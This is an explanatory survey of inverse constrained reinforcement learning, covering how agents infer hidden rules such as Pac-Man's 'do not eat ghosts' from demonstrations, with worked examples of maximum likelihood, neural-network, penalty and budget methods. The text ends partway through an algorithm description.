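# Inferring behavioral constraints from demonstrations and combining them with reward-seeking policies

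## Background: learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, receives a number (the reward) after each action and learns by trial and error to maximize the total. It works well when the reward covers everything the designer cares about, but often the reward is incomplete. For example, a reward for reaching an address quickly doesn't account for red lights or pedestrians. Other methods start from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone who already behaves acceptably, and infer what that person was pursuing or avoiding. An agent can use both, learning which actions earn reward from its own experience and what to avoid from the demonstrations.

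In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) built a small agent of this kind and had it play Pac-Man.

### Pac-Man and its hidden rule

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts roam the corridors. The player earns 10 points for each dot and another 500 for clearing the last one, but loses 1 point for every step and 500 for running into a ghost, which also ends the game. Eating either of the maze's two capsules scares the ghosts for 40 frames. A scared ghost moves at half speed, and Pac-Man can eat it for 200 points, after which it returns to the center of the maze and is dangerous again. Noothigattu and colleagues added a rule that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts. The agent has to infer this rule from recorded games in which the player almost always leaves scared ghosts alone, because it is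 neither told the rule nor penalized for breaking it.

Obeying the rule against eating ghosts greatly lowers the maximum score. The maze holds 97 dots, so a player who clears it in about 100 steps without eating a ghost scores 970 + 500 − 100 = 1370. A player who eats ghosts can score up to 2170. The extra 800 points come from eating each of the two ghosts once per capsule, at 200 points each time. Training on the score alone therefore pushes an agent hard toward breaking the rule.

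DeNero and Klein wrote the underlying game, *pacman.py*, for students at UC Berkeley. In their code, a capsule earns no points by itself and only ordinary dots count toward winning, so an agent can win without breaking the rule. A collision counts whichever side moved, so if a scared ghost wanders into Pac-Man, the agent earns the 200 points and breaks the rule even if it was standing still.

### States, policies and budgets

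A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In Pac-Man, it includes where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which dots remain, and how long the ghosts will stay scared. An *action* is a move. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. If the next state depends only on the current state, the action, and possibly chance, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. Nearly all the methods here assume this.

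Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them step by step, and the *discounted return* is the shrunken total. Its average over the runs that a policy produces measures how good the policy is:

J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, for example, a scared ghost twenty steps away has a discounted value of 200 × 0.9²⁰, or about 24 points, which is still more than the dot next to Pac-Man is worth.

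The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knew all the Q-values could pick the action with the highest one in each state. Q-learning, the method Noothigattu and colleagues use to find a high-scoring policy, starts with rough guesses of these values. After every move, it shifts its guess for that state and action toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of its highest current guess for the new state.

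Nothing so far rules any action out. A *constrained Markov decision process* does this by adding a cost function c and a budget α. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as follows:

maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α

Because costs are never negative, α = 0 means the policy may never do anything that carries a cost, and the constraint is *hard*. If α is above zero, the constraint is *soft*, and the policy may sometimes incur a cost. Suppose that eating a ghost costs 1 and everything else costs 0, and ignore discounting. A budget of 0.5 then permits one ghost every two games. It also permits four ghosts in one game out of eight and none in the other seven, because the budget limits only the average cost per game. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the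 general point that a soft constraint allows even very costly actions as long as they are rare enough.

A common way to solve such a problem is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it while the cost is below the limit. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure like this. So in practice even a constraint often enters training as a penalty, but the algorithm sets the penalty's size and adjusts it again when the task changes.

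### Two questions to ask of a demonstration

Now suppose that the cost function is unknown and all one has is trajectories from a *demonstrator*, a person or program that behaves acceptably.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward a demonstrator was maximizing. The learner knows how the environment works and looks for a reward function under which the recorded behavior would be optimal. Usually it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as dots eaten, ghosts eaten and games won, and estimates the weights. However, many reward functions fit the same behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note the extreme case in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: if the reward is zero everywhere, any behavior is optimal.

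*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) takes the reward as known and infers what was off limits from the reward that the demonstrator gave up. Anwar and colleagues observe that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task half, which they call the nominal reward, is often easy to write down. In their example, two bridges lead to a goal, and the shorter one has a lion on it. The simulator in which the agent trains contains no lion, so an agent trained there on speed alone takes the short bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. The demonstrator takes the longer bridge. Since the demonstrator also wants to arrive quickly, it would give up reward this way only if something were wrong with the short bridge.

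This works only if the learner has the nominal reward right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they make this assumption for convenience. Many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same recordings, and fixing the reward reduces their number. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, object that in real settings the reward is unknown and differs from person to person. One of their examples is a driver who prefers a longer road with better scenery. A learner that assumes all drivers minimize distance would conclude that the short road is forbidden.

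Even when the reward is right, the constraints inferred from demonstrations can include physical limits as well as rules. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never exceeds 4 m/s², because its engine can't manage more. Recordings of the car don't distinguish the legal limit from the mechanical one. The difference matters for an agent with a better engine, which could accelerate faster but would still have to obey the speed limit.

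A penalty learned with IRL can replace a constraint in the setting of the demonstrations but fail where breaking the constraint earns more. Liu and colleagues show this with a route-planning example. The shortest route earns 10 and the next shortest earns 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the second. A learner can explain this by forbidding some point on the shortest route, or by giving that point a penalty slightly larger than 1, say 1.5. Both explanations reproduce the demonstrations perfectly. But if the longer route earns only 8 somewhere else, the penalized route is worth 8.5 there, so an agent with the penalty takes it, while an agent with the constraint still avoids the forbidden point.

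The Pac-Man experiment nevertheless uses plain IRL. Noothigattu and colleagues recover a complete second reward function from the recordings. It has weights for dots, wins and losses, and a large negative weight for eating a ghost. The inferred constraint is therefore soft, although "do not eat ghosts" sounds like a hard one.

### A model of an imperfect demonstrator

People make mistakes, and a method that treated each odd move as deliberate would infer nonsense. Ziebart and colleagues proposed a model of the demonstrator that much of the later work adopts. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. Scobee and Sastry combine it with a set of constraints C:

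P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if the trajectory τ breaks no constraint in C, and P(τ) = 0 if it does

Here r(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes the demonstrator's competence, which ranges from acting at random at β = 0 to nearly perfect as β grows. The model is called *maximum entropy* because Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula by choosing the most spread-out of the distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, so that the model adds no preference that the data don't require.

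In the example of two routes worth 10 and 9, a demonstrator with β = 1 and no constraints takes the better route 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. A single trip along the worse route is unsurprising, but the probability of taking it on all ten of ten trips is about two in a million. If the better route is forbidden, that probability rises to 1. Maximum-likelihood constraint inference searches for constraints that, like this one, greatly increase the probability of the demonstrations.

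The apparent strength of the evidence depends heavily on β. In Pac-Man, a ghost is worth 200 points. With β = 1, and other things equal, passing up a single ghost would be e²⁰⁰ times less likely than eating it, so one uneaten ghost would amount to proof of a rule against eating ghosts. With β = 0.01, the ratio is about 7, and an uneaten ghost could easily be the result of clumsy play. Someone therefore has to decide how competent the demonstrator is before using the recordings as evidence.

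This form of the formula also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. For environments where outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation that holds if randomness has only a limited effect on behavior.

The model describes real people's behavior reasonably well, but only roughly. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and used it to predict routes for held-out trips. The predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, against 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. It matched at least nine tenths of the actual route on 53% of trips. On the remaining trips, drivers departed further from the predicted route, and a method that infers hidden rules has to avoid inferring one from every such departure.

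### Why show a rule, and why keep two policies

A programmer could add the rule "Do not eat ghosts" to Pac-Man in a minute. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) say in *HAVA* that hand-written rules work well in environments with simple norms, and they give Pac-Man as an example. The game is still useful for experiments because everyone knows the right answer, so an experimenter can check what the agent inferred.

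The argument for learning from demonstrations is that some rules are hard to write down. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot that makes toast or washes up. Its owner would expect it not to break plates, but that rule is hard to express in terms of joint angles and forces, and easy to forget because no human helper would need telling. Other rules change with circumstances. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the safe gap between cars merging on a highway depends on speed, traffic and weather, and an experienced driver keeps it without being able to state the formula. Varys and colleagues add that many social norms are unwritten, and that the number of norms grows quickly once agents move beyond simple games.

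They also identify a drawback of learning rules from data. People can read and check a written rule, but a learned rule is stored in numerical weights, so nobody can verify that the agent has learned all the rules that matter or that it can tell serious rules from rules of etiquette.

Noothigattu and colleagues train two policies rather than have the agent always follow what it learned from the demonstrations. The *constraint policy* π_C is trained on the reward inferred from the demonstrations, and the *reward policy* π_R is trained on the game score. An *orchestrator* chooses which policy acts at each step. A *constraint weight* λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the orchestrator values the inferred constraint relative to the score. ("Orchestration" now also means the coordination of several language models by a central controller, as in Liu and Xiong (2026), *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*.)

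They concede that using π_C throughout would seem safer, but give four reasons not to. One is that demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at scoring, in which case π_C would learn to play poorly too. This is plausible for people, but the experiment doesn't test it on them, because the recordings came from a trained program that played well, with 3% of its moves replaced by random ones. Another is that the agent may find combinations of the two policies that no demonstrator thought of, and so keep the rule while scoring higher than any of the recorded games.

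Their third reason is that trial and error can cover parts of an environment that are too dangerous, too hard to model or too dull for anyone to demonstrate. This seems the weakest of the four reasons. Where there are no demonstrations, π_R has learned nothing about the rule either, so giving it control there is safe only if there is no chance to break the rule. Pac-Man happens to be a favorable case, because a ghost is edible only while it is scared, and the state shows when that is.

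The last reason is transparency. At every step an observer can see which policy is in control, which would not be possible with a single policy trained on a blend of both rewards. But as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, it may still be unclear why π_C or π_R selects one move over another.

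## Inferring forbidden states and actions by maximum likelihood

In 2019, Scobee and Sastry published an algorithm that returns a list of forbidden states, actions and features, ranked by how much forbidding each one improves the fit to the demonstrations. Much of the later work on inferring constraints, including the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues, builds on it.

The basic idea appeared slightly earlier, in 2018, when Glen Chou and colleagues reasoned that if the demonstrator could have earned more reward on some other trajectory, that trajectory must break a constraint. This often leaves many possible constraints. In the example of the two bridges, the constraint could forbid one plank of the short bridge, the whole bridge or the turn that leads onto it. Scobee and Sastry point out that Chou and colleagues offered no principled way to rank such possibilities, and they rank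 them by likelihood instead.

### Inputs and candidates

The algorithm needs a model of the environment (its states, the actions available in each, and where each action leads), a nominal reward, and a set of demonstrations. The model can be *generic*, like the car that can reach 500 km/h, with a simple reward such as minimizing travel time. Or it can be a *baseline*, a description of a particular system from when someone understood it well. With a baseline, the inferred constraints are whatever has changed since, and the nominal reward can come from inverse reinforcement learning on older recordings.

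There are three types of candidate constraint. A state constraint forbids one state, which in Pac-Man would be one exact arrangement of Pac-Man, ghosts and dots. An action constraint forbids one action everywhere, such as moving left. A feature constraint forbids every combination of state and action that has a certain property, such as eating a ghost.

If a ban leaves some state with no permitted action, the algorithm also forbids any action that is certain to lead to that state, and repeats this until there are no more actions to forbid.

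### Why a ban can make the recordings more likely

Under the maximum-entropy model, a permitted trajectory τ has probability exp(r(τ))/Z(C), where Scobee and Sastry fold the competence parameter β into the reward. For N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

P(demonstrations | C) = exp( r(τ₁) + … + r(τ_N) ) / Z(C)^N

This holds if no demonstration breaks a constraint in C. If even one does, the probability is zero.

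The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so C affects only the normalizing sum Z(C). Forbidding something that no demonstrator did removes terms from this sum without changing the numerator. If Z is the sum before the ban and Z(C) is the sum after it, the ban multiplies the probability of each demonstration by Z/Z(C).

Let p be the total probability, before the ban, of the trajectories it would remove. Then Z_C = (1 − p)Z, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − p). This increases with p, so the best constraint is the one with the largest p among those that every demonstration respects. The algorithm therefore forbids what an unconstrained demonstrator would most probably have done but no recorded demonstrator did.

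This ranking treats all candidates as equally plausible in advance. A user who thinks a wall is more plausible than a ban on left turns has to add that assumption separately.

To find p for every candidate, the algorithm works forward through the task one step at a time and tracks the fraction of runs that would have touched each state, action or feature at least once. The earlier algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues instead counts total visits, so a run that stays in one cell for five steps counts five times, even though banning that cell would remove only one run.

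### Adding constraints one at a time

Taken literally, this reasoning has an absurd solution, which is to forbid everything that nobody did. No other set of constraints makes the recordings more likely. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by considering only single states, actions and features, and adding them one by one:

1. Compute p for every candidate that no demonstration breaks.
2. Pick the candidate with the largest p.
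3. If the improvement in fit is no greater than a threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise add the candidate to the constraints, update the model and go back to step 1.

This procedure is greedy because it takes the best single step each time and never revises earlier choices. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so exact solutions generally become impractical as the number of candidates grows. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still points to greedy search for this reason.

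Scobee and Sastry prove that after i steps, the constraints chosen by the shortcut remove at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. But the guarantee covers only how much probability the constraints remove, and a constraint can remove a lot without being a real rule.

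The stopping rule uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's predicted distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. Scobee and Sastry chose it over the raw probability of the demonstrations because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations. A new constraint reduces the KL divergence by −ln(1 − p), which is also the increase in log-likelihood per demonstration.

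With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm will forbid anything that would occur in more than about 9.5% of runs under the current model but appears in no demonstration. This cutoff is the same however many demonstrations there are, so extra demonstrations help only by visiting more places, which removes those places from the list of candidates.

### An invented example with three routes

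Suppose three routes lead to a destination, with rewards of −2, −3 and −4. With β = 1, an unconstrained demonstrator takes them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. All ten recorded trips follow the second route.

In the first round, forbidding the short route raises the log-likelihood by 1.094 per trip, which makes each trip about three times as likely. Forbidding the long route would raise it by only 0.094. The algorithm therefore forbids the short route, which is sensible because a ban would explain why all ten travelers avoided the best option.

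In the second round, only two routes remain, and the model gives the long one a probability of 0.269 instead of 0.090. Forbidding it would raise the log-likelihood by another 0.313. The long route's probability has tripled only because the short route's probability was redistributed over the remaining routes, not because of any new evidence. With a threshold of 0.1, the long route would narrowly have avoided being forbidden in the first round but would be forbidden in the second, even though the travelers may have avoided it just because it is longer.

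| Threshold | Share of runs a candidate must exceed | Routes the algorithm forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | short and long |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | short and long |
| 0.5 | 39% | short |
| 2 | 86% | none |

An agent that learned no ban takes the short route and breaks the rule, but one that learned both bans behaves correctly until roadworks close the middle route and leave it no way to get through.

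Shah and colleagues' 2026 method still uses this greedy loop. They call setting the threshold arguably the most critical step and cite an effective range of 0.01 to 2. In this example, thresholds in that range produce every outcome from forbidding nothing to forbidding everything the travelers didn't do.

The inferred constraints also depend on how competent the demonstrator is assumed to be. With β = 3, an unconstrained traveler would very rarely choose a longer route, so once the short route is forbidden, the long one accounts for only 5% of trips. Forbidding the long route too gains 0.049, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm leaves it open.

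### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. An agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, moving in any of eight directions and losing reward for distance traveled. Some cells carry a "green" or a "blue" feature. The algorithm received an unconstrained model and 100 demonstrations from an agent that obeyed some constraints. With the threshold at 0.1, it chose one feature, then one action, then four states, and all six matched true constraints.

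However, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway, so its absence from the recordings is unsurprising. The method can find only the rules that a demonstrator had reason to break. The omission is nearly harmless for an agent doing the same task, but an agent that relied on the inferred constraints to travel from the bottom-right corner to the top-left would probably break the missing rule, because that diagonal is the most direct route.

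They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws for each setting. The method inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions matched the demonstrations very closely even though many of the constraints were false. A close fit to the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the constraints are right.

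In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square. They learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then ran the algorithm on the recordings made with the obstacle, with only state constraints as candidates. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but forbidding those made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells of open floor.

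Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined these three errors. With the inferred constraints, the model predicted that more people would pass to the left of the obstacle, and this matched the volunteers' behavior better than a model with the true obstacle did. The algorithm had therefore made the recordings more likely, as it was designed to do. Scobee suggests that some unmodeled bias influenced the volunteers. If so, the nominal reward was slightly wrong, and the algorithm turned a preference for one side into a ban on walking on the other. Raising the threshold might remove these errors, but it wouldn't correct the reward.

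### Environments with random outcomes

The derivation assumes a demonstrator in effect picks a whole trajectory. When outcomes are random, demonstrators choose their actions but not the results, so a model that favors high-reward trajectories will overstate how often they get lucky.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, solve this with *causal* entropy, a version of the model in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. They calculate values backward from the end of the task:

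Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the permitted actions

The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Unlike the Q-values in Q-learning, these are calculated assuming that the demonstrator keeps choosing imperfectly after action a, rather than acting optimally. A ban lowers the value of the starting state from V to V_C, and the ratio exp(V_C − V) replaces Z_C/Z. The best candidate again has the smallest ratio, and the calculation takes the same order of computing time as the original.

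When outcomes are random, even a careful agent may slip into a forbidden state. McPherson and colleagues therefore limit the risk by forbidding any action whose probability of leading into the state exceeds ψ. Setting ψ to 0 allows no risk, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. They estimate ψ as the lowest value that still permits everything the demonstrators did. If the riskiest recorded action had a 10% chance of ending in the state, then ψ is 0.1. They also keep ψ high enough that every neighboring state has at least one permitted action.

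Their test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten slips in a different, random direction. They set ψ to 0.25 for every state, which rules out stepping into a forbidden cell on purpose but allows slipping into one. Because they fixed ψ in advance, the test doesn't show how well the method can learn a demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

The paper states that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by its fifth pick. According to the caption to the results, however, the algorithm never found the true constraints outside the area that the demonstrations covered, and its sixth pick was a false constraint at the edge of that area.

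### Continuous motion

The original algorithm also keeps a table with an entry for every state, which doesn't suit a robot arm or a car, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) cuts the continuous space into cells. It simulates the motion from the center of each cell to find the next cell, and records every candidate region the motion crosses on the way, so that no step can jump over a forbidden region.

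Stocking and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum whose state is its angle and rotation speed. There were 100 candidate regions, one of which was forbidden. After nine demonstrations, the forbidden region ranked among the five most likely, even with a coarse table of 100 cells, as long as the time step was suitable. On a pendulum that can also change length, five demonstrations were enough for the top two candidates to closely match the forbidden region. They hope to use this second model to find which joint positions people with back pain avoid when they stand up, but the demonstrations in this test were simulated.

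Tables quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. With ten divisions per variable, a table needs 100 cells for two variables and 10,000 for four. Pac-Man is already discrete, but each of its 97 dots can be present or eaten, which gives about 10²⁹ combinations before counting the positions of the ghosts.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson et al., 2022) replaces the table with sampling. The method trains a neural network to act like an unconstrained, imperfect demonstrator, runs it many times in simulation, and counts how many runs enter each candidate region. The fraction of runs that avoid a region estimates Z_C/Z. The algorithm uses the demonstrations only at the last step, when it rules out every region that a demonstration enters and picks the most likely constraint from those left. The earlier steps can be done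 in advance, so a car could in principle infer an obstacle almost as soon as it detected the car ahead swerving.

When the demonstrator is very skilled, nearly all the simulated runs stay close to the best path, and too few reach other regions to compare them. The remedy is to simulate a less skilled demonstrator, with a lower β, and reweight the results.

On the pendulum, sampling did about as well as the table when the forbidden region was near the stable resting position, and better when it was where the motion is unstable. Stocking and colleagues then had a person steer a one-tenth-scale car around an obstacle on a track. They divided the road into 28 candidate regions and inferred a constraint from each of seven drives separately. On three drives, the algorithm picked the region that best matched the obstacle. On the other four, it picked the adjacent region because the driver had turned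 slightly earlier than necessary. These are good results from a single drive each, but they show that a driver's safety margin can shift the inferred constraint.

### Choices left to the user

Users of any of these versions must choose the candidates, features, threshold and number of demonstrations, and each choice can change the inferred constraints.

The algorithm can find only constraints that are on its list of candidates. Scobee and Sastry suggest using knowledge of the system to list plausible ones. Stocking and colleagues add that candidate regions should usually be of equal size. More of the expected runs enter a larger region, so it gets a larger p and tends to be selected whether or not anything in it is forbidden.

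Features determine how far a constraint generalizes. If "eats a ghost" is a feature in Pac-Man, a single constraint can forbid it throughout the game. Without that feature, the algorithm would have to forbid ghost-eating separately for each arrangement of the maze, and each arrangement is so rare that its p would fall below any reasonable threshold. Scobee notes that constraints on features also carry over to new places that share those features. Mistaken constraints carry over too, so a false ban on a feature does more damage than a false ban on one cell.

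The user should also choose the threshold with the number of demonstrations in mind, because the stopping rule doesn't take that number into account. Stocking and colleagues provide a separate check based on Bayes' rule. Let q be the probability, before seeing any recordings, that a given constraint is real. If N demonstrations all respect it, the probability becomes

q / ( q + (1 − p)^N (1 − q) )

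(Their paper has a minus sign in the denominator, where Bayes' rule gives a plus.) In the three-route example, suppose the short route is known to be banned and a ban on the long one has a prior probability of 10%. That probability rises to 13% after one trip along the middle route and to 72% after ten. The stopping rule's gain is 0.313 in both cases.

The formula assumes that there is at most one unknown constraint and that it is the top-ranked candidate. Calculating probabilities for every combination of constraints quickly becomes intractable. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, instead infers a probability distribution over constraints, and can do so even from fragments of trajectories.

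Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so adding recordings does not always help. In the Pac-Man recordings of Noothigattu and colleagues, 3% of the moves are random. If a random move led the player to eat a scared ghost in just one of a thousand games, the algorithm could not infer the rule "never eat a ghost", even if the player avoided ghosts in the other 999. Someone would first have to find and remove that game, which requires already knowing the rule.

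## Inferring constraints with neural networks, penalties and fixed data

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm fails if the demonstrations include even one ghost eaten by accident, because it can only permit something or forbid it. It also needs a list of candidate constraints, and nobody can list every position a walking robot might get into. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that gives every combination of state and action a score between 0 and 1. Later methods use similar networks to represent penalties, budgets or probabilities instead of bans.

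### The alternating loop

The score ζ(s, a) is near 1 if action a is permitted in state s and near 0 if it is forbidden. The cost of the action is 1 − ζ. A trajectory's score, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings the whole trajectory close to zero. Training alternates between a policy and the network:

1. Train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a small budget.
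2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of steps in the demonstrations and lower the scores of steps in the policy's trajectories.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new scores.

The two adjustments cancel where the policy and the demonstrators behave alike. In places only the policy visits, the score falls and the cost rises, so training tends to steer the next policy elsewhere.

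Step 3 follows from the maximum-entropy model of the previous section, with ζ(τ) in place of the yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory is permitted. The network's parameters θ should maximize the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

L(θ) = average over demonstrations of [ β r(τ) + ln ζ(τ) ] − ln Z(θ)

Z(θ) is now the sum of exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) over all trajectories. Nobody can compute that sum for a robot, but its gradient can be estimated from samples:

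gradient of L = average gradient of ln ζ(τ) over demonstrations − average gradient of ln ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories

In the three-route example, the first policy takes the short route in 66.5% of runs and the demonstrators never do, so the downward push on that route's score is 0.665. The downward push on the long route's score is only 0.090 at first, but it grows to 0.269 once the short route is closed. The loop therefore tends toward the same false ban as the greedy algorithm. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term favoring scores near 1 to the objective, which serves roughly the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's threshold.

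A demonstrator's mistake does less damage here. Suppose ghost-eating has its own score and demonstrators eat a ghost in one game out of a thousand. That game raises the score, the ghosts the policy eats lower it, and the two effects balance when the policy also eats about one ghost per thousand games. The score ends up very low but above zero.

Training a new policy after every adjustment would be slow, so the algorithm reuses trajectories from an older policy and corrects for the difference with *importance sampling*. It weights each step by its current score divided by its score when the older policy was trained. If a step's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 since then, the step counts half. These weights become less reliable as the scores change, so the algorithm stops and trains a new policy once the estimated KL divergence between the old and the current policy passes a limit. On a simulated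 running robot, both the weights and the early stop were important to good results.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the loop on a rectangular track where an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a dollar tile. They wanted the agent to go around the track, but one trained only on the points moves back and forth on one tile. They also used two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", whose full state has 113 dimensions. Both move backward more easily than forward, and the hidden rule forbade them to go back further than 3 units. In all three tests, the loop matched the demonstrator's performance.

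So did a simpler method based on *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which trains a classifier to tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's and adds the logarithm of its output to the reward. The results differed when the constraints learned from the ant were applied to a different robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the loop's constraint allowed these agents to perform as well as a demonstrator. With the simpler method's constraint, they never broke the rule but earned less reward than an agent that ignored it, evidently because the constraint forbade too much.

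### A game over several tasks

Kim and colleagues describe constraint inference as a game. A policy player looks for behavior that earns more than the demonstrator's. A constraint player picks a cost function c, from a class fixed in advance, that makes this behavior look as costly as possible compared with the demonstrator's. If π_E is the demonstrator's policy and μ is the weight on the cost, the game is

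maximize over c and μ, and minimize over π: J(π_E, r − μc) − J(π, r − μc)

The policy player's budget is the demonstrator's own cost under c, so the learner only has to be as safe as the demonstrator, who need not be optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe.

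With a single task, the game rewards the constraint player for forbidding too many states. Policy training usually includes some randomness, so the policy has at least a small chance of reaching every reachable state. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding any state the demonstrator never visited, whether the demonstrator avoided it or had no reason to go there.

Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint, such as household chores that a robot must do without breaking plates. Each task has its own policy player, but the constraint player must choose a single cost function that keeps the demonstrators in every task within budget. This helps because demonstrators in one task often pass through places that seem forbidden in another, which is evidence that the constraint allows them.

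They tested this on an ant robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goals along the right-hand side. On a ten-by-ten map, a network trained on one task marked all 36 wall cells correctly but also marked 15 of the 64 open cells, including seven of the ten in the right-hand column. Training ten networks separately and averaging them left 16 false walls, and marking every cell that any of the ten had marked left 33. A single network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the map exactly.

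A single task was enough in two other tests, where the rule was a speed limit or a straight boundary and they allowed only cost functions that were linear in the ant's speed or position. The learned limit converged to the true one. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact limit, but the resulting policy still outperformed the demonstrator and was just as safe.

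The Pac-Man recordings all come from one task, so they carry the single-task risk. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* addresses excessive caution differently, with an algorithm called SafeQIL that learns Q-values combining expected reward with an assessment of each state's safety. The aim is a policy that makes the demonstrations likely without giving up every high-reward step that might be unsafe.

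### Penalties and budgets

In emergencies people break speed limits, and a ban can't represent that. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, infer a penalty instead, which they call the residual reward:

constrained reward = nominal reward − penalty

The penalty is a weighted sum of features, such as being in a particular cell, making a particular move or standing on a blue tile. MESC-IRL is inverse reinforcement learning with the nominal part of the reward held fixed. It compares how often the current policy and the demonstrators encounter each feature. If the policy steps on blue tiles 1.2 times per run and the demonstrators 0.2 times, the penalty on blue rises in proportion to the difference. Because the nominal reward is fixed, the penalties are in the same units as that reward and show how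 much of it a demonstrator would give up to avoid a violation.

To compare penalties across environments, they convert each one into a probability that the feature is constrained:

probability = sigmoid( (penalty − σ) / σ )

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ measures how widely rewards vary in the environment. A penalty of σ gives 50% and a penalty of 2σ gives 73%. But a penalty of zero still gives 27%, so the output is better read as a score than as a literal probability.

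Glazier and colleagues ran MESC-IRL on Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid, where the constraints are hard. When they counted anything above 0.6 as a constraint, it did better than the greedy algorithm with few demonstrations and about as well with many. They then generated random grids in which one action in ten fails and is replaced by a random one. Each grid had six constrained cells, six blue cells and six green cells. False and missed constraints both fell sharply as demonstrations increased, and with a suitable cutoff the method almost never added a constraint that wasn't there.

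These grids are a limited test of soft constraints. Each violation carried a 50-point penalty and each straight step a 4-point penalty, so a demonstrator would take twelve extra steps to avoid one violation, and few detours on such a small grid are that long. Because all violations had the same penalty, the test also doesn't show whether the method can distinguish a serious rule from a minor one.

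A budget is another way to make a constraint soft. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer a cost function for rules of this kind, such as using no more than 3 units of energy on average. Their method keeps a collection of policies and repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward within the budget under the current cost function, and add it to the collection.
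2. Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget.

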